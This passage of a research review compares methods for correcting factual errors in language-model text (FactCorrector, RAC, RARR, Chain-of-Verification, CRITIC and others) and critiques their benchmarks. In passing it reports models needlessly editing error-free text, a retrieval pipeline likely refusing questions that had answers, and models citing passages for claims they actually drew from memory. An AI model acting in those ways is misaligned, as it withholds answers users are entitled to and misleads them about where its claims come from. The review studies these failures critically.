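6. A model receives the draft, the doubtful claims and the pages linked to the false ones, and rewrites the text.

The graph assigns a probability to each combination x of true and false values:

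P(x) = (1 ÷ Z) × f₁(x) × f₂(x) × … × fₘ(x)

Each f measures how well the combination fits one link or one starting assumption, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A claim starts at 0.5 and a page from a reliable source at 0.99. The system calculates a claim's probability by adding up P(x) over all the combinations in which that claim is true.

Suppose every page is fully reliable and has no links to the other pages. A supporting link with probability p multiplies the odds that a claim is true by p ÷ (1 − p), and a contradicting link divides them by the same amount. With two supporting pages at 0.8 and one contradicting page at 0.9, the odds are 4 × 4 ÷ 9, or about 1.8 to 1, so the claim has a 64% chance of being true and stays in the text. RARR would have changed the claim if it had retrieved only the contradicting page. However, the links don't record whether one page copied its facts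 from another, so two pages that share a copied mistake count as separate sources.

FactCorrector counts a claim as true if its score is above 0.5 and false if it is below. If no page bears on a claim, its score stays at exactly 0.5, and FactCorrector instructs the reviser to remove it. RAC keeps such claims when it uses labels, so FactCorrector will delete more invented prizes than RAC does, but also more real ones that the search missed.

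The weighing is expensive. A draft with 20 claims and three different pages for each needs up to 1,200 comparisons between claims and pages.

### What FactCorrector gained and lost

The team built a dataset, VELI5, from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of its answers are the ones Reddit users voted highest, and half are deliberately wrong answers written by a Mixtral model. The table gives the percentage of claims supported in 200 of these answers, before and after correction. The last two columns show results for simple rewrites done in a single prompt, one using pages found by searching for the question and the other using only the model's memory.

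| Model | Before | FactCorrector | RAC | Rewrite with search | Rewrite from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 97 | 91 | 96 | 95 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 70 | 93 | 86 | 91 | 91 |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 74 | 93 | 88 | 86 | 94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62 | 84 | 85 | 79 | 72 |

The starting figures differ because each row's model also did the judging. FactCorrector has the best average, but with three of the four models, a rewrite from memory scored within two points of it or higher. This is little evidence for self-correction, since Reddit users wrote half of the drafts and the other half were deliberately wrong answers generated by Mixtral. A capable model can write a better answer than either kind of draft, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen similar content in training.

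A more serious problem is that the scores in the table come from FactReasoner, the factuality checker that also selects which claims FactCorrector should change. FactCorrector keeps a revision only if FactReasoner rates it higher than the text it replaces, so its measured precision can hardly fall, even if the revisions make the text less accurate.

This matters most on AskHistorians, a set of 200 answers to history questions, where the original answers typically had more than 89% of their claims supported. The team reports relative gains,

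gain = 2 × (after − before) ÷ (after + before)

and FactCorrector's gains in precision ranged from 0 to 0.04. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues contrast this with losses for every other method. Their own table is kinder to RAC, which gained 0.03 with Llama and 0.12 with gpt-oss and lost ground with the other two models.

The human check is more informative. Annotators reviewed 30 VELI5 answers corrected by FactCorrector. Before correction, the answers contained an average of 2.3 incorrect claims and 4.4 correct ones. The annotators judged that FactCorrector fixed 67% of the incorrect claims, preserved 61% of the correct ones in full and 9% in part, and failed to preserve 28%. For each answer, that is roughly 1.6 errors fixed and 1.2 correct claims lost. The annotators' categories don't separate deleted claims from claims that became false, and a precision score would count only the false ones.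 The sample was small, and the results varied widely between answers.

### Edits to text that has no errors

Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLFEC*, measured over-editing directly by giving correctors error-free text. They collected Chinese professional writing on current affairs, finance, law and medicine. They planted factual errors in some paragraphs, language errors in others and both in a third group, and left some error-free.

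The four methods tested were plain prompting, two retrieval pipelines and an agent. The two-stage pipeline corrects the language first, then searches and corrects the facts, while the one-stage pipeline does both in a single pass. The agent lists places to check and searches when needed. A separate tool rejects any edit whose target text doesn't appear exactly once in the paragraph. The table gives edits per 100 characters of error-free text, so the correct value is zero.

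| Model | Prompt only | Two-stage search | One-stage search | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.46 | 1.15 | 1.09 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.30 | under 0.30 |

At the dataset's average paragraph length of 466 characters, DeepSeek with two-stage search would make about five edits to a paragraph that needed none, and the GLM agent would make fewer than one. Paragraphs with both kinds of error needed only 0.72 edits per 100 characters, and DeepSeek's two retrieval pipelines both exceeded that rate on paragraphs with no errors.

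Every model edited clean text even without search, but search more than doubled the rate for DeepSeek and Qwen. Running two correction passes was worse than running one for three of the four models, perhaps because the model looks for something to change on each pass. Kai and colleagues found that models often justified their changes as "more formal" or "more standard". The rates cover wording and punctuation as well as facts, so they are not rates of new false claims, but they do show that models asked for corrections will readily make some even when the text is clean.

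GLM with one-stage search did best on paragraphs whose only planted error was factual. It made 78% of the required corrections, but only 53% of its edits were scored as correct. The scoring accepts only one exact correction for each error, so it counts some reasonable edits as wrong.

Planted language errors could also hide factual ones. In one medical text, the diagnosis was both wrong and mistyped. Models often corrected the spelling to "urethritis" but missed that the symptoms matched vaginitis.

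In the paper's results for factual errors, the row for DeepSeek with plain prompting exactly repeats its figures for mixed errors. Its score of 44 is far above the 11 to 30 of the other three large models, even though its recall of factual errors across the whole dataset was only 19%. The mistake raises the reported average F1 for prompting without search to 26.9. Without DeepSeek, the average is 21.1, further below the 49.7 average for one-stage search. Two of the Kimi agent's F1 scores also don't follow from the precision and recall printed beside them. Neither problem affects the edit rates.

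### When a checker passes the wrong claim

A corrector leaves a claim unchanged when its checker judges that a page supports it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) examined how far such a judgment can be trusted when a model writes an answer with retrieved passages in its prompt and cites them. They investigated whether a claim came from the passages or the model had recalled it and attached a citation.

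To test whether the model uses the passages or its memory, they find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask the question again. If the model now gives the false number, it was using the passages, and if it repeats the original, it was using its memory. They discard the case if the answer contains neither. For instance, when they changed the year in the passages about the Seljuk Empire to 1866, Qwen2.5 7B still wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of those passages as support.

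Across six small models, the share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% to 15.7%. The rate depends on how implausible the false date is, since it is reasonable for a model to reject a wildly wrong year. With dates only two to five years off, the rates were 4.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 8.5% for the 14B version. An early version of the test left the passages' titles unedited, so a model could still find the right year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this roughly halved the rates.

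Abbas and colleagues then tried to tell the two kinds of claim apart with four entailment checkers similar to SelfCheckGPT's entailment scorer. The average ROC-AUC was 53, barely better than guessing, and the checkers did no better when given only the cited passage. With Qwen2.5 7B, the cited passage contained the claim's number for none of the claims from memory and for 96.5% of the other cited claims. One checker still gave the claims from memory a higher average support score, 0.33 compared with 0.21.

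Abbas and colleagues attribute this to how models choose citations. A model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so a check for agreement finds no error. This explanation is convincing for ordinary answers, where memory and passage usually agree, but less so for the experiment, where the cited passage gave a different year. A good checker should have caught the mismatch between 1037 and 1866, so the result also suggests that these checkers miss a changed number when the rest of the passage matches.

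This study covers answers that models wrote with retrieved text, not the editing of finished drafts, so its rates don't apply to correctors, though the weakness of the checkers probably does. If a corrector uses a similar checker and the draft has the wrong year, the checker may accept a page with the right year as support, and the error will stay. RAC and FactCorrector can use large language models for this step, which may well do better, but Abbas and colleagues didn't test them.

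The distinction between support and origin also partly applies here. When a model writes a draft from memory, a page found later is not the origin of its claims but can still be good evidence for them, provided the search would also have found pages that disagree. The reviser's own sentences are more doubtful. If the reviser supplies a new date from memory and the system cites the retrieved page as its source, the citation misstates where the date came from.

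### Missing, outdated and wrong sources

Li and Flanigan examined 100 TruthfulQA answers that GPT-4o had written with search and then corrected with RAC, and found faults in ten. Bad retrieval caused four of these, more than any other step. Two came from wrong labels, two from errors that the correction step left in place, one from a badly extracted claim and one from a new error. One of the two researchers did the checking, without knowing which answers were which, and ten faults are too few to establish firm proportions.

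An outdated page is hard to recognise by itself, because it was once correct. In one CLFEC paragraph, the draft said an official regional list had 136 items. Two search results agreed, but a third gave 123. The agent noticed the conflict, searched again, identified 123 as outdated and left 136 unchanged. A corrector that keeps only one snippet would have missed the conflict, as RARR did in the peaches example. Kai and colleagues give this as an example and don't report how often the agent resolved such conflicts.

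Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong source more systematically. For each of 100 true claims from Wikidata, they gave the correctors one text that supported the claim and one that contradicted it with misinformation. The correctors should have left every claim unchanged. The table shows how often another model judged that the output kept the original claim's meaning.

| Model | FactCorrector | RAC |
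|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 87% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 77% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 78% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66% | 89% |
| Granite 4.0 Tiny | 97% | 84% |

On average, FactCorrector changed the meaning of 22% of the true claims and RAC changed 18%. The graph gave no overall advantage here because, in the simplified formula, one supporting page and one contradicting page with equal probabilities cancel out and leave the claim at 0.5. Weighing pages helps when right pages outnumber wrong ones, or when the system has another reason to trust one page more.

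A model's own knowledge often doesn't stop it from repeating errors in the passages. In the substitution test, Qwen2.5 7B could produce the original number for 220 of the claims without any passages. When the passages gave a false number, it repeated that number in 191 of those cases. In another example, it wrote that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967. The 14B version was more useful in about a quarter of its records, where it reported the number in the passages but also gave the number from its own knowledge and wrote that the source seemed wrong. Smaller Qwen models almost never did this, and Llama 3.1 8B did it in fewer than 1% of its records.

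## What happens when both approaches are applied to the same drafts

Most comparisons between self-checking and search change several things at once. For example, when Chain-of-Verification outscored PerplexityAI on biographies, the two systems used different models and wrote texts of very different lengths. Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025) came closer to a controlled test in *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*. They ran Chain-of-Verification and RARR on the same 819 news summaries and varied whether each system got its answers from the memory of GPT-4o mini (the OpenAI model that also did the checking and rewriting), a search engine, or the news article the summary was based on.

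The summaries come from SummEdits, a test set whose makers altered details in correct summaries of 2023 news stories and had people judge whether each altered version was still accurate. The unaltered summary serves as the reference. For most of the search runs, Vladika and colleagues gave the model the top five snippets from Google, Bing or DuckDuckGo. They also ran RARR on full articles, splitting the returned pages into passages and keeping the five closest to the query.

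An entailment model estimated the probability that each revised summary implies the reference, contradicts it or does neither. A language model then scored the summaries for factuality, relevance and overall quality, using a prompting method called G-Eval. The table gives average scores out of 100. Lower is better for contradiction, and higher is better for the rest.

| System and source of answers | Entailment | Contradiction | Factuality | Overall |
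|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Verification, memory | 30 | 42 | 45 | 50 |
| Chain-of-Verification, Google snippets | 41 | 34 | 50 | 56 |
| Chain-of-Verification, Bing snippets | 37 | 35 | 46 | 49 |
| Chain-of-Verification, DuckDuckGo snippets | 31 | 41 | 42 | 47 |
| Chain-of-Verification, original article | 43 | 18 | 63 | 70 |
| RARR, memory | 45 | 40 | 62 | 65 |
| RARR, Google snippets | 40 | 32 | 56 | 67 |
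| RARR, Bing snippets | 49 | 35 | 60 | 69 |
| RARR, DuckDuckGo snippets | 32 | 40 | 49 | 60 |
| RARR, full articles (range for three engines) | 24–28 | 30–32 | 50–51 | 63–64 |
| RARR, original article | 47 | 19 | 67 | 75 |

### Did search beat memory?

The scores are mixed, although Vladika and colleagues conclude that search worked better than memory for both systems. Eight of the nine search settings lowered contradiction, but only three raised the overall score and only two raised factuality, one of them by a single point. RARR's factuality was 62 from memory and at most 60 with search, although its overall score rose from 65 to 69 with Bing snippets.

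The lower factuality scores may be due to the judge's instructions, which were to penalize heavily any fact that the reference doesn't contain. Under that rule, a true detail from a web page counts as an invention. RARR's revisions also differed more from the reference in wording when it used search, as they would if it had added material. The drop from 62 to 60 or below could therefore reflect true additions as well as false claims.

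A fall in contradiction doesn't prove that accuracy improved. When RARR used full articles from Google, contradiction fell from 40 to 30, but entailment also fell, from 45 to 24. The revised summaries more often neither implied nor contradicted the reference, which happens when a revision drops or replaces something the reference states. Vladika and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant passages from the articles. In a separate run with Llama 3.1 70B, Chain-of-Verification from memory scored 11 on contradiction, lower than GPT-4o mini with the original article. But Llama wrote much longer revisions, and half of the probability went to "neither".

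The choice of search engine clearly affected the scores. With both models, both systems scored lower overall using DuckDuckGo snippets than using memory. RARR scored best overall with Bing when it used GPT-4o mini and with Google when it used Llama. Vladika and colleagues suggest DuckDuckGo as a free alternative to Google, which charged $5 per 1,000 queries, and Bing, which charged $10. But at five questions per summary, checking all 819 summaries would have cost about $20 with Google or $41 with Bing, a small saving given DuckDuckGo's lower scores.

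### What the original article adds

The original article was the only source that raised every judged score for both systems. Chain-of-Verification's contradiction score fell from 42 when it worked from memory to 18 when it used the article, and RARR's fell from 40 to 19. On this measure, the evidence mattered much more than the procedure for using it. A reference passage also helped SelfCheckGPT's better scorers.

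With Google snippets, each system achieved only about a third of that reduction. The difference is roughly the effect of having to find evidence instead of being given it. The original article is better evidence than any search could be expected to return, because the reference summarizes that article. Someone checking a news summary will usually have the article, so the result is directly useful there, but no such document exists for a biography written from memory.

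A good deal of contradiction remained even with the article. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, lists three points where retrieval can fail: finding evidence, deciding which source to trust, and using what the source contains. Supplying a verified passage removes the first two problems, so the remaining contradiction of 18 or 19 must come from the questions, the answers, the rewriting or the entailment model.

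The entailment model is probably not the main cause. In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, Xie and Ni (2026) scored 43 accurate SummEdits summaries with a similar model before any editing. The average scores were only 2 for contradiction and 84 for entailment. Neither system came close to those scores with the article in its prompt.

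### The missing baseline

Vladika and colleagues don't report scores for the unedited summaries in either the main results or the appendix, so their table can show whether one source of answers worked better than another, but not whether any of the revisions improved on the drafts.

Xie and Ni drew 100 summaries at random from the same collection, and 57 contained errors. Before editing, the sample averaged 48 for entailment and 42 for contradiction. If the full set of 819 has a similar mix, RARR from memory barely changed the scores (45 and 40), while Chain-of-Verification from memory lowered entailment by about 18 points without reducing contradiction. On the same assumption, RARR with Bing snippets (49 and 35) removed some contradictions but didn't bring the summaries closer to the reference overall.

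This comparison is rough because the sample is small and Xie and Ni averaged their scores over individual claims. The judged scores can't be compared at all, because the two experiments used different models as judges. Xie and Ni's judge gave the unedited summaries 81 for factuality, higher than any revision scored in the earlier experiment.

### How the two systems rewrite

One SummEdits story concerns the founder of Ozy Media, an American digital media start-up, who was arrested on fraud charges. The altered version describes the company as triumphant and thriving, rather than troubled and struggling as in the reference, and the scheme as one to sell the company rather than prop it up. Using Bing snippets, RARR changed these details to "ailing", "struggling" and "support" and kept the text as a single sentence.

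Chain-of-Verification, with the same search engine, produced five sentences, which name the founder, Carlos Watson, and add that the company has shut down and its chairman has stepped down. Vladika and colleagues describe this version as more informative, but it contradicts itself by stating that Watson has been arrested and, two sentences later, that there is no information about his arrest. One of the searches probably found nothing about the arrest, and the model copied that result into the summary.

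In another story, the James Webb Space Telescope had taken a new image of a galaxy cluster that let astronomers see details nobody had seen before. The altered version changed "new" to "old" and "astronomers" to "biologists". Chain-of-Verification caught the "biologists" error with all three search engines, but none of its revisions restored the detail that the image was new. Instead, they gave accurate information about what the telescope is for.

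These differences may have little to do with how the systems check facts. RARR's prompts contained six worked examples with short, local edits. Chain-of-Verification's prompts contained none, although Dhuliawala and colleagues had used examples in the original method. Its final prompt was for a "refined answer", with no instruction to keep the draft's length or wording. Vladika and colleagues attribute the difference in length to the examples. RARR's 15-point lead in overall score from memory therefore can't be credited to its way of checking. A fairer test would give examples to both systems or to neither.

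Twenty-five computer science students rated revisions of ten summaries that RARR and Chain-of-Verification had made using Bing snippets. On a scale where 1 is best, RARR averaged 0.68 and Chain-of-Verification 0.54. The G-Eval scores for the same revisions were close, at 0.65 and 0.52. Each system's average combines 250 student ratings but covers only ten stories, so a few unusual stories could shift the result. The students also saw no revisions made from memory, so only the automatic scores can be used to judge whether search helped.

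### An earlier test with the search tool removed

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had already tried a similar comparison on questions with short answers. In their method, a model reasons its way to an answer. It then criticizes the answer for plausibility and truthfulness, using Google searches, and writes a corrected one. The search tool opens the top result and returns up to 400 characters. The model makes at most three corrections and stops early if its answer doesn't change in two consecutive rounds.

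For the version without search, Gou and colleagues kept the prompts the same and had the model write the evidence itself. This isolates the effect of search better than comparing two different systems would. The table gives average F1 scores for 500 questions from each of the AmbigNQ, TriviaQA and HotpotQA datasets. The ReAct method searches while working out its first answer.

| | Text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |
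|---|---|---|
| First answer, from memory | 59.7 | 62.1 |
| Majority vote among ten answers | 60.2 | 64.6 |
| CRITIC without search | 59.7 | 64.4 |
| CRITIC with search | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| ReAct | 60.2 | 61.6 |
| ReAct, then CRITIC with search | 65.3 | 68.0 |

Without search, CRITIC did not improve the scores of text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, and added 2.3 points for ChatGPT. Majority voting did equally well. With search, CRITIC added 5.6 points for text-davinci-003 and 7.7 for ChatGPT. For ChatGPT, search added 7.6 points over the version without it on questions from AmbigNQ and 6.8 on HotpotQA, but only 1.8 on TriviaQA, where the model already answered most questions correctly.

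Searching after drafting also beat searching first, the reverse of what Li and Flanigan found for most models writing biographies. ReAct did particularly badly on TriviaQA, where ChatGPT's F1 fell from 79.2 to 69.8. A model that replaces a correct answer from memory with one based on a short, unhelpful snippet can do worse than one that never searches. Drafting from memory first preserved more of the correct information ChatGPT could produce without searching. This was a weakness of one method and the models of early 2023, so it is weak evidence about current systems that search before answering.

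Gou and colleagues also ran CRITIC with an oracle label, so that it revised only wrong answers. Comparing this run with the ordinary one gives a rough estimate of how often CRITIC spoiled right answers. On AmbigNQ, ChatGPT's first answers exactly matched an accepted answer for 51.8% of the questions. The figure rose to 69.6% when CRITIC revised only wrong answers and to 62.0% when it could revise any answer. If it repaired the same wrong answers in both runs, it spoiled right answers to 7.6% of all the questions in the ordinary run. The same calculation gives 5.8% on TriviaQA and 4.0% on HotpotQA. Some of these may be right answers that CRITIC only reworded, since the scoring required an exact match.

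### Where search made the difference

When Tie and colleagues tested the two methods with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RARR made more repairs and did less damage than Chain-of-Verification overall, but its advantage in repairs came from only one test. In their benchmark, AQUA is a set of mathematics problems.

| Wrong answers corrected / right answers spoiled | HotpotQA | GPQA | AQUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Verification | 52.1% / 6.7% | 31.6% / 8.1% | 36.0% / 8.0% |
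| RARR | 51.3% / 4.5% | 30.7% / 5.5% | 49.3% / 4.3% |

On HotpotQA, the test closest to fact-checking, RARR and Chain-of-Verification corrected about the same share of wrong answers. At Claude's starting accuracy, RARR would produce a net gain of about 20 right answers per 1,000 questions, compared with two for Chain-of-Verification. Nearly all of that difference comes from RARR changing fewer right answers to wrong ones.

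This could mean that evidence made the model less likely to change right answers. It could equally mean that RARR's prompts encourage smaller edits, as they seem to have done with the news summaries. Running RARR from memory, without retrieval, would help separate the two explanations, but Tie and colleagues didn't test this. The gap in spoiled answers is only two to four percentage points, so it should be confirmed on larger question sets.

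Their token counts are harder to use. On 150 competition mathematics problems, they list an average of 2,019 tokens for Chain-of-Verification and 533 for RARR, with accuracy of 75.0% and 76.3%. But they also list 791 tokens for a plain answer with no correction. A system that writes an answer and then revises it should use more than that, so RARR's count probably leaves something out.

Tie and colleagues also ran the methods in sequence, passing the result of a search-based method to a self-checking one. They report higher accuracy on GPQA and competition mathematics, but longer response times. Some of the gain in accuracy may again come from the extra attempts. DeepSeek-V3, which already scored highly without correction, improved little with either kind of method.

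### Searching only when memory is uncertain

A system can also use self-checking to decide whether to search. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026) built such a system around Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

1. The model answers the question from memory, and the pipeline splits the answer into claims.
2. The model checks whether the claims fit the terms of the question and scores how reliable they seem. If the score reaches a threshold, such as 70, the pipeline returns the answer without searching.
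3. Otherwise, it identifies the subject and searches a list of trusted sources for that field. If these have nothing useful, it searches the open web.
4. The model discards irrelevant documents, writes a new answer from the rest and checks each claim against them.
5. If the new answer fails the check and no sources are left, the pipeline apologizes instead of answering.

Unlike RARR, the pipeline replaces a doubtful draft with a new answer, so it doesn't have to fit a correction into existing text. It also discards whatever was right in the draft.

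Haque and colleagues tested the pipeline on questions from five datasets. They report how often a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, judged the pipeline's answer better than Llama's unaided one, which isn't the same as accuracy.

| | Questions | Pipeline preferred | Tie | Unaided answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA, roles people held between given dates | 86 | 72 | 10 | 4 |
| MMLU Global Facts, world statistics | 50 | 39 | 8 | 3 |
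| FreshQA, recent facts and false premises | 150 | 97 | 37 | 16 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 150 | 82 | 56 | 12 |
| HaluEval, general questions | 150 | 75 | 45 | 30 |

The pipeline helped most with exact dates and numbers, which a small model is least likely to remember. The comparison shows that a small model benefits from search. It doesn't show whether checking memory first was a good idea, because Haque and colleagues didn't test a version that always searches.

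The paper reports the share of questions answered without a search only for HaluEval, where it was 20%, or 30 questions. Those 30 answers should be the same as the unaided ones and therefore count as ties. If so, the pipeline searched for the other 120 questions, and its answer was judged better for 75, equally good for 15 and worse for 30, or a quarter of them. The paper doesn't report how many of the 30 unsearched answers were wrong, which matters because nothing later in the pipeline can catch those errors.

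Skipping a fifth of the searches doesn't reduce the cost by a fifth, since every question goes through the memory check. Let m be the cost of drafting and checking an answer from memory, s the cost of the search stage, and e the share of questions that skip it. The average cost per question is

m + (1 − e)s

while a system that always searches first pays s. Checking memory first is cheaper only if m is less than es. With e = 0.2, the memory stage has to cost less than a fifth of the search stage. Haque and colleagues give no times or prices, so we can't tell whether it did. Their experiment did reveal one practical cost of relying on an outside service. Sixty-four of the 150 TimeQA questions produced no result because the team used up its search quota.

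Search also introduced new kinds of error. Haque and colleagues attribute about 14 of the 65 losses to cases where the pipeline accepted a false premise. Asked about Lionel Messi's second World Cup win, it found reports of his 2022 victory and wrongly confirmed that he had won a second. In about nine cases, a side topic in a retrieved document distracted the model, and in about four it misread a table or list. The largest group, about 30, were common-knowledge questions that Llama could answer well without search.

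The pipeline may also decline to answer too often. On FreshQA, 116 of its 150 outputs were denials with no factual claims to check, and Haque and colleagues call them all correct. But they also say only 39% of the questions, or about 59, contained a false or unresolved premise. Some of the other denials could be correct "no" answers, but many may well be refusals of questions that had an answer.

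A model can also combine its memory with search results in the same answer. Huang describes ASTUTE RAG, a system in which the model writes down what it remembers and groups it with the retrieved passages that agree. Labels record the source of each piece of text. Keeping the labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on Natural Questions but lowered it by 0.7 on TriviaQA, so identifying the source of a statement didn't reliably help the model answer correctly.

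### Pooling sources and judges

Xie and Ni's system for news summaries, published in August 2026, searches for evidence on every claim. It collects the first 2,000 characters of the original article, summaries of up to three Wikipedia pages and up to five DuckDuckGo results. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Chat each rate how strongly this evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1. If the average is above 0.5, a third model, Qwen-Plus, corrects the claim with as few changes as possible. The system repeats this up to three times.

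The table shows the average scores for the 100 summaries before and after correction.

| | Entailment | Contradiction | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 accurate summaries | 84 → 84 | 2 → 2 | 99 → 99 |
| 57 summaries with errors | 21 → 25 | 72 → 69 | 67 → 69 |

The system left every accurate summary unchanged, while all the correctors tested on error-free text in *CLFEC* altered some of it. But it also left most of the errors uncorrected. Contradiction in the faulty summaries fell by only three points, although the system had at least the opening of the original article. RARR did far better when given the article in Vladika and colleagues' test, where average contradiction across the whole set was 19.

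The rule for flagging claims probably explains part of this. If one model rates a claim 1 and the other rates it 0, the average is exactly 0.5 and the claim passes. The prompt that extracts claims focuses on names, dates, numbers and places, so it could miss altered adjectives such as "thriving". An error would also be hard to catch if its correction appears after the first 2,000 characters of the article. Xie and Ni suggest lowering the threshold, which would catch more errors but risk changing accurate summaries.

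Xie and Ni report a factuality score of 82 and compare it with 60 for RARR with Bing. They took the RARR score from Vladika and colleagues, who used a different model as the judge. With Xie and Ni's own judge, the summaries scored 81 before any correction, so correction raised the score by one point. They also compare edit distances, but their figure measures the distance between the revision and the draft, while the earlier one appears to measure the distance between the revision and the reference.

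A second test replaced Qwen-Plus with Llama 3.3 70B. With Llama, the system made no edits, and the scores returned to those of the uncorrected summaries. Xie and Ni present this result as a sign of robustness because no score changed by more than two points, but two points was the entire improvement in entailment and contradiction with Qwen-Plus across the 100 summaries.

This caution requires many model calls. For a summary with five claims, one round takes about 16: one to extract the claims, five to write search queries and ten to rate the evidence. Each summary took 60 seconds on average. An editor with the article open could check a short summary in about the same time.

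Human ratings were more favourable than the automatic scores. Three people with training in journalism or related fields compared 50 summaries before and after correction, without knowing which was which. Average factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 on a five-point scale, while readability stayed about the same. That 0.36-point gain is hard to reconcile with a system that changed only a small fraction of the summaries, since an unchanged summary should get the same rating twice. Even if each corrected summary gained a full point, 36% of the sample must have changed. Xie and Ni don't report how many summaries changed.
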